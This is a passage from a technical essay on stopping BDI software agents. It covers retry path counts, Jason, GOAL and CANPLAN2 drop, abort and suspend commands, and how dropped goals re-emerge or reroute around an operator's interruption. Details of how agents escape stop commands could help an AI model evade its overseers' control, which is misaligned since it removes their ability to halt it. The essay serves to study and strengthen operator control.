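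A goal with two plans, one consisting of action a and the other of action b, has j = 2, ℓ = 1 and d = 1. The formula for success gives 2 + 2 = 4 paths: a works; b works; a fails, then b works; b fails, then a works. The formula for failure gives 2! × 1² = 2 paths, since a and b can fail in either order. Without retries there would be only two successful and two failed paths.

In a tree with one more layer, the root goal has two plans, each consisting of an action, a subgoal like the one just described, and another action. Each plan can succeed in 4 ways. It can fail in 7 ways: one at the first action, two at the subgoal, and four at the last action, one for each way of achieving the subgoal. The root goal therefore has 2 × 4 + 2 × 7 × 4 = 64 successful paths and 2 × 7² = 98 failed ones, or 162 in all. Without retries it would have 14. Winikoff and Cranefield ran this tree and the smaller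 one in JACK and got the same counts, 162 and 6.

The same reasoning applies to the journey home, if all three plans are usable throughout. The train and bus plans can each fail at four steps and the bicycle plan at one. An agent that retries therefore has 69 ways to get home and 96 ways to fail, compared with 3 and 9 for an agent that never retries.

The numbers grow very quickly in larger trees. The examples below all have ℓ = 1.

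| Plans per goal (j) | Subgoals per plan (k) | Layers (d) | Goals in the tree | Successful paths without retries | Failed paths without retries | Successful paths with retries | Failed paths with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 128 | 614 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 91 | 1,594,323 | 6,337,425 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 259 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 6.52 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
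| 3 | 4 | 3 | 157 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 4.18 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

Winikoff and Cranefield concede that uniform trees are unrealistic, so they also analysed a business-process application at the carmaker Daimler. Its tree has 57 goals, with alternative plans only at the lowest level. Assuming one action per plan, it has 294,912 successful paths without retries and about 9.7 × 10¹¹ with them. Assuming four actions per plan, the number with retries rises to about 3 × 10²⁰. The real tree thus has fewer paths than a uniform tree of similar size, but retries still multiply the number by at least a few million. They consider these figures underestimates because Daimler's actual plans were more complicated than short lists of actions. They worked from a published diagram of the tree and did not run the system.

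### How likely the goal is to survive

An agent with retries usually succeeds, even though every uniform tree in the table has more failed paths than successful ones. Most of the failed paths require many separate failures, so they are very unlikely.

To show this, Winikoff and Cranefield assume that each action fails with the same probability, independently of the others. With retries, the probability that a goal fails is the probability that any given plan for it fails, raised to the power j. Without retries, it is the probability that the chosen plan fails. The results below are for trees with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and ℓ = 1.

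| Chance that an action fails | Layers of goals | Chance that the root goal fails, without retries | Chance that the root goal fails, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 5% | 3 | 72% | 0.81% |
| 5% | 4 | 98% | 0.86% |
| 1% | 2 | 7% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 3 | 22% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 4 | 55% | 0.006% |

Without retries, the root goal becomes steadily less likely to succeed as the tree grows, because more actions can go wrong. Retries almost eliminate this effect.

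A lack of applicable plans raises a goal's chance of failing more than failed actions do. Winikoff and Cranefield add a 5% chance that no plan is applicable each time the agent looks for one. In the four-layer tree with a 5% chance of action failure, this raises the root goal's chance of failing from 0.86% to 16.5%.

### Interruptions as failed actions

If each interruption counts as one failed action, these results apply to an agent whose operator occasionally halts it. An operator who halted one action in twenty at random would almost never prevent the agent from achieving its goal.

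Winikoff and Cranefield's breakdown of a small tree by number of failures shows the same thing more directly. The tree has two layers, with two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, and 2,946 paths with retries. Exactly one action fails on 72 of those paths, and all 72 succeed, so a single interruption never stops the agent from achieving its root goal in this tree. Two actions fail on 346 paths, and the agent still achieves the goal on 248 of them.

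But a path count is not a probability, and it doesn't measure how many interruptions the operator needs. Every failed path in this small tree contains between two and six failed actions, so an operator who halts every action the agent tries will make the goal fail after at most six interruptions. In the tree with about 10¹⁰⁷ paths of each kind, the formulas imply a range of 3 to 183. Three are enough if each one stops an action directly in one of the root goal's plans, because the whole plan then fails. It takes 183 if the interruptions keep landing where the agent can recover most often. The journey home takes exactly three interruptions.

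The probabilities have a different weakness as a model of interruption, because they assume that failures are random and independent. An operator who objects to the goal will keep interrupting, and one who knows the program can choose where to interrupt. Even if failures are random, the same formulas give the two-layer tree an 88% chance of failure when half of all actions fail. The low failure probabilities, which are reassuring for an ordinary user and worrying for an operator, apply only to agents that are interrupted occasionally.

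The limit on the number of interruptions also depends on the uniform model's assumption that an agent never uses the same plan twice in the same attempt at a goal. Many agents break this assumption. Winikoff and Cranefield note that if an agent sets its goal again without recording which plans it has tried, it has infinitely many possible paths. Jason's backtracking pattern and CAN's restart rule both work this way, so no fixed number of interruptions is certain to exhaust the paths to such a goal.

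Trees of this size have too many paths to test a stop command on every one. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) considers a weaker standard, "all edges", which requires the tests to take each branch in the program at least once, in any combination. The smallest tree in the table of path counts needs only 141 tests by this standard, and the other three need 6,391, 1,585 and 10,777. Turning off failure handling enormously reduces the number of paths but does not reduce the number of tests by much.

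Winikoff describes all edges as a minimum, and notes arguments for the stricter standard when a program's behaviour depends on its history. An agent's response to a stop command depends on its history because its remaining plans are the ones it has not yet tried. A set of tests could cover every branch by interrupting the train, the bicycle and the bus on separate journeys, without testing what the agent does when its operator stops all three in a row.

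## Withdrawing the goal

An operator who wants the agent to stay where it is can withdraw the goal "go home" instead of interrupting the train, bicycle and bus plans one after another. The agent then has no reason to choose any of the three. BDI platforms commonly have a command that removes a goal, but these commands differ in how much else they remove and in what happens to the plan that needed the goal.

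### Four Jason commands

Jason has four commands for ending a goal early, and Bordini and Hübner give each one a formal rule. The rules act on three collections:

- I holds the intentions that are ready to run.
- E holds the events that await a response. If a plan set the goal, the event also holds that plan's intention, which waits there until the agent has chosen a plan for the goal. A request from outside comes with an empty intention.
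- A holds the actions in progress, each with the intention that is waiting for its result.

An intention contains a goal G if one of the plans in its stack is a plan for G. Leaving aside the matching of variables, the rules are:

- `.drop_intention(G)` deletes every intention that contains G, in all three collections.
- `.drop_desire(G)` deletes the same intentions, and also every event in E that announces G as a new goal.
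- `.succeed_goal(G)` finds the plan that called for G in each of these intentions. It deletes everything above that plan and moves the plan on to the step after G.
- `.fail_goal(G)` finds the same plan. If it is a plan for some goal P, the command posts the goal-deletion event −!P with the intention attached. If it is a plan for anything else, such as a change in the agent's beliefs, the command deletes the intention.

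All four commands are steps that a programmer writes into the agent's plans. An operator's order therefore reaches the agent as a message, and the goal is unaffected until the agent has selected that message from its events, found a plan for it and executed the step containing the command. The delay depends on the functions that select events and intentions, which Hübner and colleagues expect to differ between agents.

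Suppose the programmer has made "catch the train" a subgoal whose plan begins with a further subgoal, "buy a ticket". The agent has walked to the station, checked the train and reached the ticket machine. The operator then applies a command to the middle goal, "catch the train". The table shows each goal in the stack and the remaining steps in its plan.

| Level | Before | After `.drop_intention` or `.drop_desire` | After `.succeed_goal` | After `.fail_goal` |
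|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | | Goal-deletion plan for "go home" |
| 3 | Buy a ticket: pay | | | Buy a ticket: pay |
| 2 | Catch the train: buy a ticket, board | | | Catch the train: buy a ticket, board |
| 1 | Go home: catch the train, walk from the far station | | Go home: walk from the far station | Go home: catch the train, walk from the far station |

The last column follows the 2010 rule and assumes that the programmer has written a goal-deletion plan for "go home". If there is none, the agent discards both the event and the stack.

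### Dropping an intention or a desire

For this stack, the two drop commands have the same result. Both delete "catch the train" and "go home", because the rule removes the whole stack if the goal appears anywhere in it. An operator who objected only to the train, and would have been happy to take the bus, therefore cancels the whole journey.

According to *Class drop_intention*, a page of Jason's documentation, the command also produces no event, so the agent runs no goal-deletion plan and does no clean-up. If the agent had already reserved a seat, the reservation stands. If an action is in progress, the rule deletes the record that was waiting for its result but contains nothing to stop the motors.

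The two commands differ when a goal has no plan yet. Just after the agent reaches the step "catch the train", Jason has posted an event for the new goal, and the journey's stack is waiting with that event. The stack contains "go home" but not "catch the train", because the agent hasn't yet chosen a plan for that step. `.drop_intention` applied to "catch the train" therefore matches nothing, and the agent goes on to buy its ticket. Once the agent has chosen a plan, the same command would delete the whole journey.

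A root goal has the same gap. If a user asks the agent to go home and the operator immediately tries to cancel the request with `.drop_intention`, the goal may still be only an event. The command then has no effect, and the agent sets off.

`.drop_desire` closes this gap by deleting the event. But a subgoal's event holds the parent's intention, so deleting the event also deletes the journey.

Neither command checks steps the agent has yet to reach. Suppose the plan for returning the library book ends with the step "go home". Until the agent gets to that step, the intention does not contain the goal, so both commands leave the intention alone and the agent goes home from the library. The release notes (Jason, 2024) list another command, `.drop_future_intention`, added in 2018. Jason's *Class drop_future_intention* explains that it removes any intention with a plan that will call for the goal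 later. Using it here keeps the agent from going home, but also leaves the library book unreturned.

### Succeeding or failing a goal

`.succeed_goal` is meant for a goal that has come true for some other reason, which makes the rest of the work unnecessary. When an operator uses it to stop the agent, the program treats an unachieved goal as achieved. The agent is still at the ticket machine, but its plan continues as if the train ride were over. The next step is the walk home from the far station, so the agent may start walking home from the ticket machine.

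The result can be worse when the goal was a safeguard. If Alice's manager ended the clearance goal this way, a Jason assistant would go on to submit the paper without clearance. The same could happen after a goal-deletion plan that only cleans up.

`.fail_goal`, by contrast, treats the goal as one the agent cannot achieve, and so triggers whatever the programmer has written to handle failures. The effect depends on which goal-deletion event the command posts, and the sources disagree about which one that is.

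Under the 2010 rule, failing "catch the train" posts the event for its parent, "go home". The 2006 paper by Hübner and colleagues describes the same behaviour under an older name, `.dropGoal(g,false)`. In their example stack of three goals, g0, g1 and g2, failing g1 posts −!g0. They reason that if the agent cannot achieve g1, the plan that needed g1 must fail. If "go home" has the backtracking pattern, the agent then looks for another route.

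Jason's current documentation, *Class fail_goal*, gives a different rule. The command posts the event for the goal it names, so failing "catch the train" posts −!catch_train. If that goal has the backtracking pattern, the agent immediately tries to catch the train again, even though the command was meant to end that goal.

The interpreter may also pass the failure down the stack. In a revision of the source code by jomifred (2016), the search starts at the failed goal and moves down until it finds a goal with a goal-deletion plan in the plan library. Lecture notes by Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), in *Multiagent Systems*, give the example of an agent with five nested goals, g1 to g5. When g5 fails and only g3 has a plan for failure, the search skips g5 and g4 and posts the event for g3. In jomifred's revision, if a plan runs several branches in parallel and needs all of them, a goal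 failure that isn't handled within its own branch makes the interpreter drop the other branches too.

An operator therefore needs to know which version of the rule applies and which goals in the stack have goal-deletion plans to predict what `.fail_goal` will do. If no goal in the stack has such a plan, the command ends the journey under either version.

The published rules for `.succeed_goal` and `.fail_goal` also leave out root goals, because both refer to the plan that called for the goal, and no plan called for "go home". Of the four, `.drop_desire` applied to "go home" itself best suits an operator who wants the journey to end. It removes the goal whether or not the goal has a plan, and it triggers no goal-deletion plan, but it leaves the seat reserved.

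### Dropping by meaning in GOAL

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, defines a version of the GOAL language in which the agent's state consists of a set of beliefs Σ and a set of goals Γ. The state has no record of plans under way, so there is no stack to delete. The programmer writes conditional actions, which the agent may take if it has certain beliefs and certain goals. When a goal is removed, the agent can no longer take any action that depended on it.

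The command `drop(φ)` removes every goal that entails φ:

⟨Σ, Γ⟩ becomes ⟨Σ, Γ without {ψ ∈ Γ : ψ ⊨ φ}⟩

Every goal entails `true`, so `drop(true)` empties the goal base. `drop(false)` removes nothing, because only a self-contradictory goal entails `false`, and GOAL does not allow such goals.

The paper's main example is a shopping agent whose user has asked for two books, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Michael Bratman. The agent starts with the single goal of having bought both. GOAL treats the logical consequences of a goal as goals, unless the agent already believes them, so buying each book is a goal too. If the user drops "have bought the Dennett", the agent loses that goal and also the joint goal, which entails it. It keeps the goal of buying the Bratman. In Jason, dropping one part of a larger task would delete the whole task.

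But the command changes only the goal base, so if the Dennett is already in the shopping cart, it stays there. The agent can pay whenever the cart contains a book it still has the goal of buying, and the payment covers everything in the cart. It would therefore still buy the Dennett when it pays for the Bratman.

Dropping by entailment also leaves weaker goals in place. An agent with the goal "be at home" also has the goal "be at home or at the hotel", by the rule about consequences. The second goal does not entail the first, so it survives `drop(be at home)`. If the programmer has written an action for the second goal, the agent may still end up at home.

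The test for entailment does not use the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent has the goal of being at 12 Elm Street and believes that 12 Elm Street is home. "Be at 12 Elm Street" does not entail "be at home" by logic alone, so a command to drop "be at home" leaves the goal in place. Jason's commands have a similar limitation because they match goals by their form. In both languages, the operator has to describe the goal the way the program represents it.

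GOAL also puts no limit on the delay. An agent can drop a goal in any state, but the programmer has to write the drop as a conditional action, such as "if the operator has said stop, drop the goal of being home". The semantics guarantee only that the agent will keep coming back to each of its conditional actions. If the condition stays true, the drop will happen eventually, but the agent may take any number of other actions first.

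### Aborting a goal and cleaning up

The reserved seat and the book in the cart are the kind of leftovers that led Harland and colleagues to separate aborting from dropping. They credit only SPARK, among the six existing platforms that they compare, with clean-up code for aborted tasks. Their own procedure for aborting a goal is short:

1. The agent aborts the plan that it is executing for the goal, if there is one.
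2. When no plan for the goal is active, it drops the goal.
3. It tries no other plan for the goal, even if one is applicable.

Aborting only the plan omits the third step. The first step may take a lot of work, because the agent applies the same procedure to each subgoal under way beneath the plan.

In Alice's case, the assistant has already obtained a paper number from her company's registry and finished tracking the abstract. It is now waiting for her manager's reply about clearance while it tracks the writing of the paper. Alice finds that she cannot travel to the conference and tells it to abort the submission goal. The order of events is as follows:

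1. The assistant runs the abort-method of the clearance plan, which cancels the request to the manager.
2. The clearance plan reports failure to the clearance goal.
3. The assistant runs the default abort-method of the plan for tracking the writing, which has nothing to clean up.
4. That plan reports failure to its own goal.
5. The assistant drops the clearance goal.
6. It drops the goal of tracking the writing.
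7. It runs the abort-method of the submission plan, which tells the registry that the paper number is obsolete.
8. The submission plan reports failure to the submission goal.
9. The assistant drops the submission goal.

Clean-up runs from the bottom of the tree to the top, so a plan's abort-method runs only after everything beneath the plan has finished. The order could matter here if, for example, the message to the manager had to quote the paper number.

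If work stopped in the same order, the assistant might take further steps towards the submission while it was still cleaning up lower-level tasks. The formal version prevents this by giving every goal and plan an address that includes the addresses of its ancestors. The submission goal is 2.1, its plan is 3.2.1, and the clearance goal within that plan is 4.3.2.1. A command to abort 2.1 immediately marks every task whose address ends in 2.1. A guard before each ordinary step fails for marked tasks, so all their ordinary work pauses at once. In the prototype's trace, the command arrives at step 7, the assistant cancels the request at step 8 and the paper number at step 9, and the whole process is finished by step 11.

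The scheme also handles a goal that has no plan yet, which `.drop_intention` misses. In *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues describe the life of a goal as a series of states. A new goal that the agent has not started on is "pending", and if ordered to abort it, the agent drops it without any clean-up.

### What the procedure assumes

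The agent finishes any action it has started, and Harland and colleagues set no limit on how long an action may take. How quickly the agent can stop therefore depends on how finely the programmer has divided the work into actions. If "drive to the depot" is a single action, an operator cannot stop the drive once it has started.

An abort-method may be any program, but its purpose is to bring things to a stable state rather than to reverse earlier actions, since trying to reverse them may do further harm. Abort-methods belong to whole plans, not single actions, partly because a method for every action would add too much overhead. The programmer therefore has to write one method that works at whatever point in the plan the order arrives. For example, the method has to handle the case where Alice's order reaches the assistant before it has sent the clearance request, so there is nothing to cancel.

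The rule against aborting a clean-up is meant to prevent an endless series of clean-ups for unfinished clean-ups. In the goal life-cycle of Thangarajah and colleagues, therefore, no command can interrupt a goal in the "aborting" state, even if its abort-method is doing damage.

Dropping the goal avoids the wait for clean-up that comes with aborting it. Harland and colleagues generally prefer to abort, but they accept that a plain drop can be right in an emergency. An operator who sees a robot heading for a person should not have to wait for it to cancel its bookings. When an operator calls off a paper submission, waiting for clean-up is probably right.

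### Suspending a goal

Suspending a goal does not withdraw it, because the agent still has the goal. In *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008), an agent that suspends a goal attaches a reconsideration condition to it. Once the condition is true, the agent reconsiders the goal and by default resumes work on it.

In their example, Alice has asked for a new laptop and for help with travel to a conference, but she cannot afford both. The assistant suspends the laptop purchase until more money is available, then resumes it by default. If Alice no longer needs a laptop by then, she has to rely on the assistant to notice this when it deliberates.

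The choice of condition therefore determines how much control the operator keeps. If the operator suspends the journey home "until I say otherwise", only the operator can start it again, but if the condition is "until the rain stops", the agent can resume the journey then without further instruction.

Platforms differ in how they suspend and resume goals. In Jadex, a goal is suspended when its context condition turns false, and the agent may take it up again once the condition is true. Jason attaches no condition. According to its *Class suspend*, every intention for the goal stops until the agent executes a `.resume`. This gives the operator more control, provided no other plan in the agent's library contains a `.resume` for the same goal. Harland and colleagues also require an explicit signal in their 2017 semantics, and leave attached conditions to later work.

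An agent may finish a plan even after the operator suspends the plan's goal. The agent first pauses the goal and everything beneath it, then runs each plan's suspend-method from the top down. This is the reverse of the order for aborting, because a parent's suspend-method may abort everything below it. The method may also let the plan run to the end, which Harland and colleagues suggest for plans that are quick and use no resources.

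An agent that resumes a suspended goal may also switch to a different plan. Before continuing a plan that has no special resume-method, the agent checks that the plan's in-condition still holds. If it doesn't, the agent aborts the plan and may try another for the same goal. For example, if an operator suspends a journey while the agent is on its way to the train, the agent may resume the journey by bus.

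The bookkeeping is easy to get wrong, and the paper contains such an error. Suspending the submission cancels the clearance request, because the company gives clearance only to work in progress. The specification has the assistant send the request again when it resumes, but in the published trace the assistant goes straight back to waiting for the manager's reply to the cancelled request. In another trace, Alice aborts the submission while it is suspended, and the assistant cancels the request and the paper number a second time. This does no harm here, but it could if the clean-up included refunding a payment.

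Withdrawing one goal may also free the agent to resume another. In the goal life-cycle paper, Thangarajah and colleagues describe three rescue robots searching for survivors of an air crash. One, Alpha, interrupts its search to help another, Bravo, carry a survivor. Before Alpha arrives, Bravo reports that the survivor is already back at the base, so Alpha aborts the goal of helping and resumes its search. Its designers want this behaviour, but an operator who aborted Alpha's current goal to keep it still would see it drive off in another direction.

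A request does not guarantee suspension either. Thangarajah and colleagues (2008) list a request from another agent among the reasons that can lead an agent to suspend a task, along with resource conflicts and changes in priority. Whether the agent complies depends on the requester's authority. In Alice's case, they give the user complete authority.

### Finding the right level of the tree

Aborting a goal keeps the agent from trying another plan for that goal, but the agent may still have other plans for the goal above it. Suppose the operator finds the agent at the ticket machine and uses Harland and colleagues' procedure to abort "catch the train". The agent drops that goal and the ticket purchase beneath it. The train plan for "go home" cannot work without the train, so it fails. "Go home" is still active, it is raining, and the bus plan is applicable. The agent walks to the bus stop,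 just as it did when the operator aborted only the train plan.

The same thing can happen with any subgoal. A subgoal is a step in a plan for the goal above it, so withdrawing the subgoal interrupts that plan, and the agent may respond by rerouting. This is explicit in the 2017 semantics, where a goal that the agent has aborted ends in failure. Harland and colleagues discuss a program of the form (G₁ ▷ G₂) ∥ G₃, in which G₂ is the fallback for G₁ and G₃ runs in parallel. They note that when the agent aborts G₁, it adopts G₂.

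The withdrawn subgoal can reappear under another plan. Suppose Alice's manager, worried about confidential material, aborts the assistant's clearance goal. The assistant then cannot register a clearance form under that goal, even if Alice is senior enough. But if the programmer has written a second plan for submitting papers that also includes a step for obtaining clearance, the assistant can adopt it when the first plan fails. It then sets a new clearance goal with a new address. The ban on other plans applied only to the old goal, so the assistant may send the manager the same request again.

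Jason's drop commands avoid the reroute by removing the parent goals too. But an operator who wants the agent to take the bus instead of the train cannot do this by dropping "catch the train", because that also removes the journey goal. With either approach, the operator has to name the right goal.

One way to choose is to start from the action that looks wrong and work upwards. At each goal, the operator asks whether it would be acceptable for the agent to achieve this goal by some other route. At the ticket machine, the answers might be:

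| Goal | If the operator objects to paying for a ticket | If the operator objects to the train | If the operator objects to the agent going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket | Acceptable if free | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Catch the train | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Go home | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

The operator should withdraw the highest goal that is unacceptable by any route. In the second column of answers, that goal is "catch the train", and the agent then switches to the bus, as the operator wants. In the third, it is "go home", and withdrawing anything lower leaves the agent free to try again. In the first column, every goal is acceptable, so the operator should stop the plan that involves paying and leave the goals in place.

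This method requires the operator to know which goals the action serves. An agent at a ticket machine may be going home, or it may be buying a ticket for somebody else. The action doesn't reveal which, so the operator has to inspect the program's records. A Jason program can test whether the agent currently has a given goal, and a command for examining the state of intentions was added to Jason in 2020. In the scheme of Harland and colleagues, a task's address shows all its ancestors. The GOAL agent described above keeps no such record. It may have the goals of holding a ticket and being at home, but its state doesn't indicate that one serves the other.

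The operator also has to choose whether to withdraw every goal of a certain kind or only a particular one. Jason's commands act on every intention with a matching goal. If the agent is buying tickets for two journeys, `.drop_intention` applied to "buy a ticket" deletes both journeys. An address identifies one goal in one tree, so the other purchase goes ahead. Matching suits an operator who wants no ticket purchases at all, while an operator who objects only to this journey is better served by an address.

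Some objections match no goal in the tree, because the programmer divided the work by what the agent has to do rather than by what an operator may care about. For example, Alice's manager wants to keep confidential material out of print. If the manager aborts only the clearance goal, the assistant may find another way to submit the paper. Aborting the submission goal prevents that, but it also ends the tracking of Alice's writing, which the manager doesn't object to. The manager has to accept one of these outcomes or have a programmer change the plans.

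If the objection is to the whole journey, the stop command should withdraw the root goal, "go home". That tree has no higher goal that could send the agent another way, but whatever first led the agent to adopt "go home" may lead it to do so again.

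## Clearing the whole intention structure, and why dropped goals return

An operator who can't tell which goal lies behind an action, or has no time to find out, can order the agent to drop all its goals at once. This is the broadest stop available inside the agent, and the operator doesn't have to choose the right level of the goal tree. But it removes only the goals the agent has already adopted. The beliefs and rules that produced those goals stay in place, and in some agent programming languages they recreate a deleted goal within one execution cycle.

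### The intention structure in PRS

Georgeff and Ingrand's *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (1989) describes an early BDI program, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). They applied it to faults in the thrusters that control the space shuttle's orientation. PRS's intention structure holds every task the system has chosen to carry out, now or later.

In the example, the intention structure contains three intentions at once. The first is waiting for the pressure in a fuel tank to fall below a threshold. The second has just set a goal, such as connecting one shuttle subsystem to another, and is waiting for a plan. The third is a "metalevel" plan, a plan about the system's own plans, that is working out how to achieve that goal.

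The intentions are also ordered, and PRS cannot run one until it has completed or dropped those before it. If an operator deletes only the current intention, PRS may therefore start the next one. PRS may also start a waiting intention. When the condition for one comes true, PRS by default starts on it immediately and suspends whatever else it was doing. Emptying the whole structure prevents both the next intention and any waiting ones from starting.

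Georgeff and Ingrand do not describe a single command that clears the whole intention structure, but a PRS plan can contain actions that operate directly on the system's intentions, so a programmer could write such a command.

The structure would not necessarily stay empty, because PRS forms new intentions in response to new beliefs as well as new goals. A warning alarm on the shuttle, for instance, can trigger a plan for dealing with it, and by default the new intention goes to the front of the order. PRS looks for newly usable plans after every basic action because its designers wanted it to react quickly to emergencies, and clearing the intention structure would not slow that reaction.

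### Commands that drop everything

In its overview of built-in commands, Jason lists three that clear a whole category:

- `.drop_all_intentions` removes all the agent's intentions.
- `.drop_all_desires` removes the agent's desires.
- `.drop_all_events` removes the events in the interpreter.

The first two differ in the same way as `.drop_intention` and `.drop_desire`. Clearing only the intentions can leave a recent request in the queue, while clearing the desires removes the request too.

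The queue also holds events that are not goals, such as the news that night has fallen. Bordini and Hübner do not count these events as desires, but the agent may respond to one by setting a goal. An operator who wants nothing left over should therefore clear both the desires and the events. Clearing only the events leaves any intention that is ready to run, but may delete one that is waiting for a subgoal's plan, because Jason stores that intention inside the subgoal's event.

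None of the three commands changes the agent's beliefs or its plan library. In the formal semantics, Bordini and Hübner keep those two in one part of the agent's description, called the agent program, and the intentions, events and pending actions in another, called the circumstance. Commands that drop goals change only the circumstance. The agent can still acquire goals, because its plan library still contains the plans that set new goals when its beliefs change.

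In GOAL, `drop(true)` empties the goal base. de Boer and colleagues define it so that the beliefs stay exactly as they were, and they treat the agent's set of conditional actions as fixed. Two kinds of conditional action can defeat the command. One has a condition that mentions only beliefs, such as "if there is a book in the cart, pay". The agent can take this action with no goals at all. (The shopping agent's own payment rule does require a goal, so `drop(true)` would disable it.)

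The other kind contains `adopt`, the command that adds a goal. An agent can adopt any logically consistent goal that it does not believe it has already achieved, including one it has just dropped. This is a problem for the operator because the agent is guaranteed to keep returning to each of its conditional actions. Suppose one is "if the operator has said stop, drop everything" and another is "if the room is dirty, adopt the goal of a clean room". As long as both conditions stay true, the agent will keep dropping the goal and adopting it again, and it may do any amount of cleaning in between.

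### How deleting a goal brings it back

CANPLAN2 makes re-adoption easy to trace, because Sardina and Padgham gave the language an explicit store of goal-creating rules, the motivation library. Each rule pairs a condition with a goal. Their example, adapted from Rao, is a cleaning robot:

RoomDirty ∧ ¬Busy ⇝ Goal(¬RoomDirty, clean, HasWork)

If the robot believes the room is dirty and that it is not busy, it adopts the goal that the room not be dirty. It pursues this goal with its plans for "clean" and drops the goal if it comes to believe it has work to do.

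Write M for the motivation library, B for the beliefs and Γ for the intention base, which is the set of current intentions. The agent adds a goal G to Γ when three things are true:

1. M contains a rule ψ ⇝ G.
2. The agent believes ψ.
3. G is not already in Γ as a top-level goal.

The third condition keeps the agent from adding the same goal again in every cycle. It is also why deletion fails. CANPLAN2 has no command for deleting intentions, so suppose the operator edits the agent's records directly between two cycles, while the robot is cleaning. Suppose also that "busy" refers only to work other than cleaning, and that the robot has no such work.

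1. Before the edit, the rule is in M and the robot believes its condition. The goal is in Γ, so the third condition is false and the agent adds nothing.
2. The operator empties Γ. The library and the beliefs are unchanged, so all three conditions are now true.
3. In the next cycle, the robot has no intention to execute. The cycle continues anyway: the agent takes in any new events and then updates its goals. It finds that the rule applies and puts the goal back in Γ.
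4. In the following two cycles, the agent takes up the goal and selects a plan. In the one after that it can execute the plan's first action, and the robot is cleaning again.

By deleting the goal, the operator changed only one of the three conditions, from false to true. Deleting it again has the same effect, so the operator could keep the robot still this way only by deleting the goal every few cycles.

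In the formal cycle, the agent cannot decline to adopt the goal, because it applies every goal rule that it can before the cycle ends. Sardina and Padgham's informal explanation of the rule, that the agent "should consider adopting" the goal, might suggest otherwise.

The condition about being busy can even cause a stop command to start a job that the robot was not doing before. Suppose the robot notices that the room is dirty while it is delivering a parcel. It does not start cleaning, because it is busy. If the operator then clears all its intentions and the robot registers that it is idle, the rule applies and the robot starts to clean.

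The opposite can happen if the delivery plan itself adds the belief "busy" at the start and deletes it at the end. If the operator clears everything halfway through, the plan never reaches the step that deletes the belief, so the robot goes on believing it is busy and leaves the room dirty. It will resume cleaning as soon as something corrects the belief, though until then an observer might conclude that the stop command had worked.

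The robot can also hold more than one copy of a goal, because the third condition checks only top-level goals. If the robot is already cleaning a room as a step in preparing it for guests, the rule can add a second goal of cleaning the same room. An operator who aborts one leaves the other in place.

### Other sources of the same goal

The cleaning robot's rule checks the robot's beliefs in every cycle. Plans in Jason respond instead when the agent gains or loses a belief, so a goal that depends on such a change may take longer to return.

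The museum robot that Hübner and colleagues programmed in Jason starts to patrol when it perceives that night has fallen. Suppose a guard clears all the robot's goals at eleven in the evening. The robot still correctly believes that it is night, but it stays where it is because the event that set the goal is over. It starts to patrol again at sunset the next day, so an hour-long test of the stop command would not reveal the problem.

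Maintenance goals are harder to clear because for much of the time there is nothing to delete. A maintenance goal is a goal to keep something true, as opposed to making it true once. Williams, in *Goal-based programming*, gives the example of keeping a bank balance above zero. Jason has no special construct for this, so Hübner and colleagues supply a plan pattern. Its central line, for a condition g, is:

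`-g : true <- !g.`

An agent with a maintenance goal g, such as keeping an account balance positive, sets g as an ordinary goal when it stops believing g. While the balance is positive, g is not in the agent's events or intentions. The maintenance goal exists only as a plan in the library, which none of the clearing commands changes. If the operator clears all events and intentions on Monday and the account is overdrawn on Tuesday, the agent still starts moving money.

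A goal can also come back from outside the agent. Sardina and Padgham mention as sources requests from other agents and social norms, such as an obligation to keep one's workplace in good condition. If a user asks again for something that the operator has cancelled, the agent treats it as a new request, since clearing the goals leaves no record that anyone objected to them. Another program might automatically repeat its request whenever it gets no reply. Jason's `.at` command schedules an event for later, so a designer should check whether the clearing commands cancel events that are still pending.

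Finally, the agent may have passed the goal to another agent. Jason agents can send messages to each other, create new agents and clone existing ones. Each agent has its own intentions, so clearing one agent's goals does not clear another's. The same applied to the shuttle application, where Georgeff and Ingrand ran several communicating copies of PRS.

Suppose Alice's assistant has asked a travel agent program to book her flight to the conference, and Alice then clears all the assistant's goals. The travel program still books the flight. When it reports back, the assistant gains the belief "flight booked". If the assistant's library has a plan that reserves a hotel in response to this belief, the assistant starts working on the trip again.

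### What the agent loses

Clearing everything also stops tasks that nobody objected to. If the operator of a shuttle system emptied the intention structure, they would delete the task that was waiting for the tank pressure to fall. When the pressure fell, the system would do nothing unless another plan responded to the new reading.

The single-goal versions of Jason's drop commands run no clean-up. If the commands that clear everything work the same way, the agent abandons every task at whatever point it had reached. For example, the museum robot's cleaning and charging goals might never return, although the operator may well have wanted both to resume later.

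The robot should clean up only one piece of waste at a time, so the program adds a belief as a flag when the robot starts on a piece and removes the flag when the robot finishes or fails. If the robot sees more waste while the flag is set, it adds the new piece to a waiting list, which it turns to only when it removes the flag. Suppose the operator clears all the robot's intentions while it is picking up a bottle. Dropping the goal does not count as finishing or failing, so the flag stays. The robot then adds every new piece of waste to the list and never picks any up.

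Charging has a similar weakness. When the battery level falls below 20%, the program deletes the belief "battery charged", which triggers the goal of charging. The belief returns only when the battery is full. If the operator clears everything while the robot is on its way to the power supply, the belief is already gone, so later readings cannot delete it and trigger the goal again, and the robot eventually runs out of power.

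Whether a cleared goal returns therefore depends on how the program triggers it, which has little to do with what the operator wants. A rule that tests the agent's current beliefs, like the one in CANPLAN2, restores the goal almost immediately. A plan that waits for a change may restore it the next day or never. The same robot can contain both, so one order to clear everything may fail to stop its cleaning but permanently stop its charging.

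### Repairing the intentions that remain

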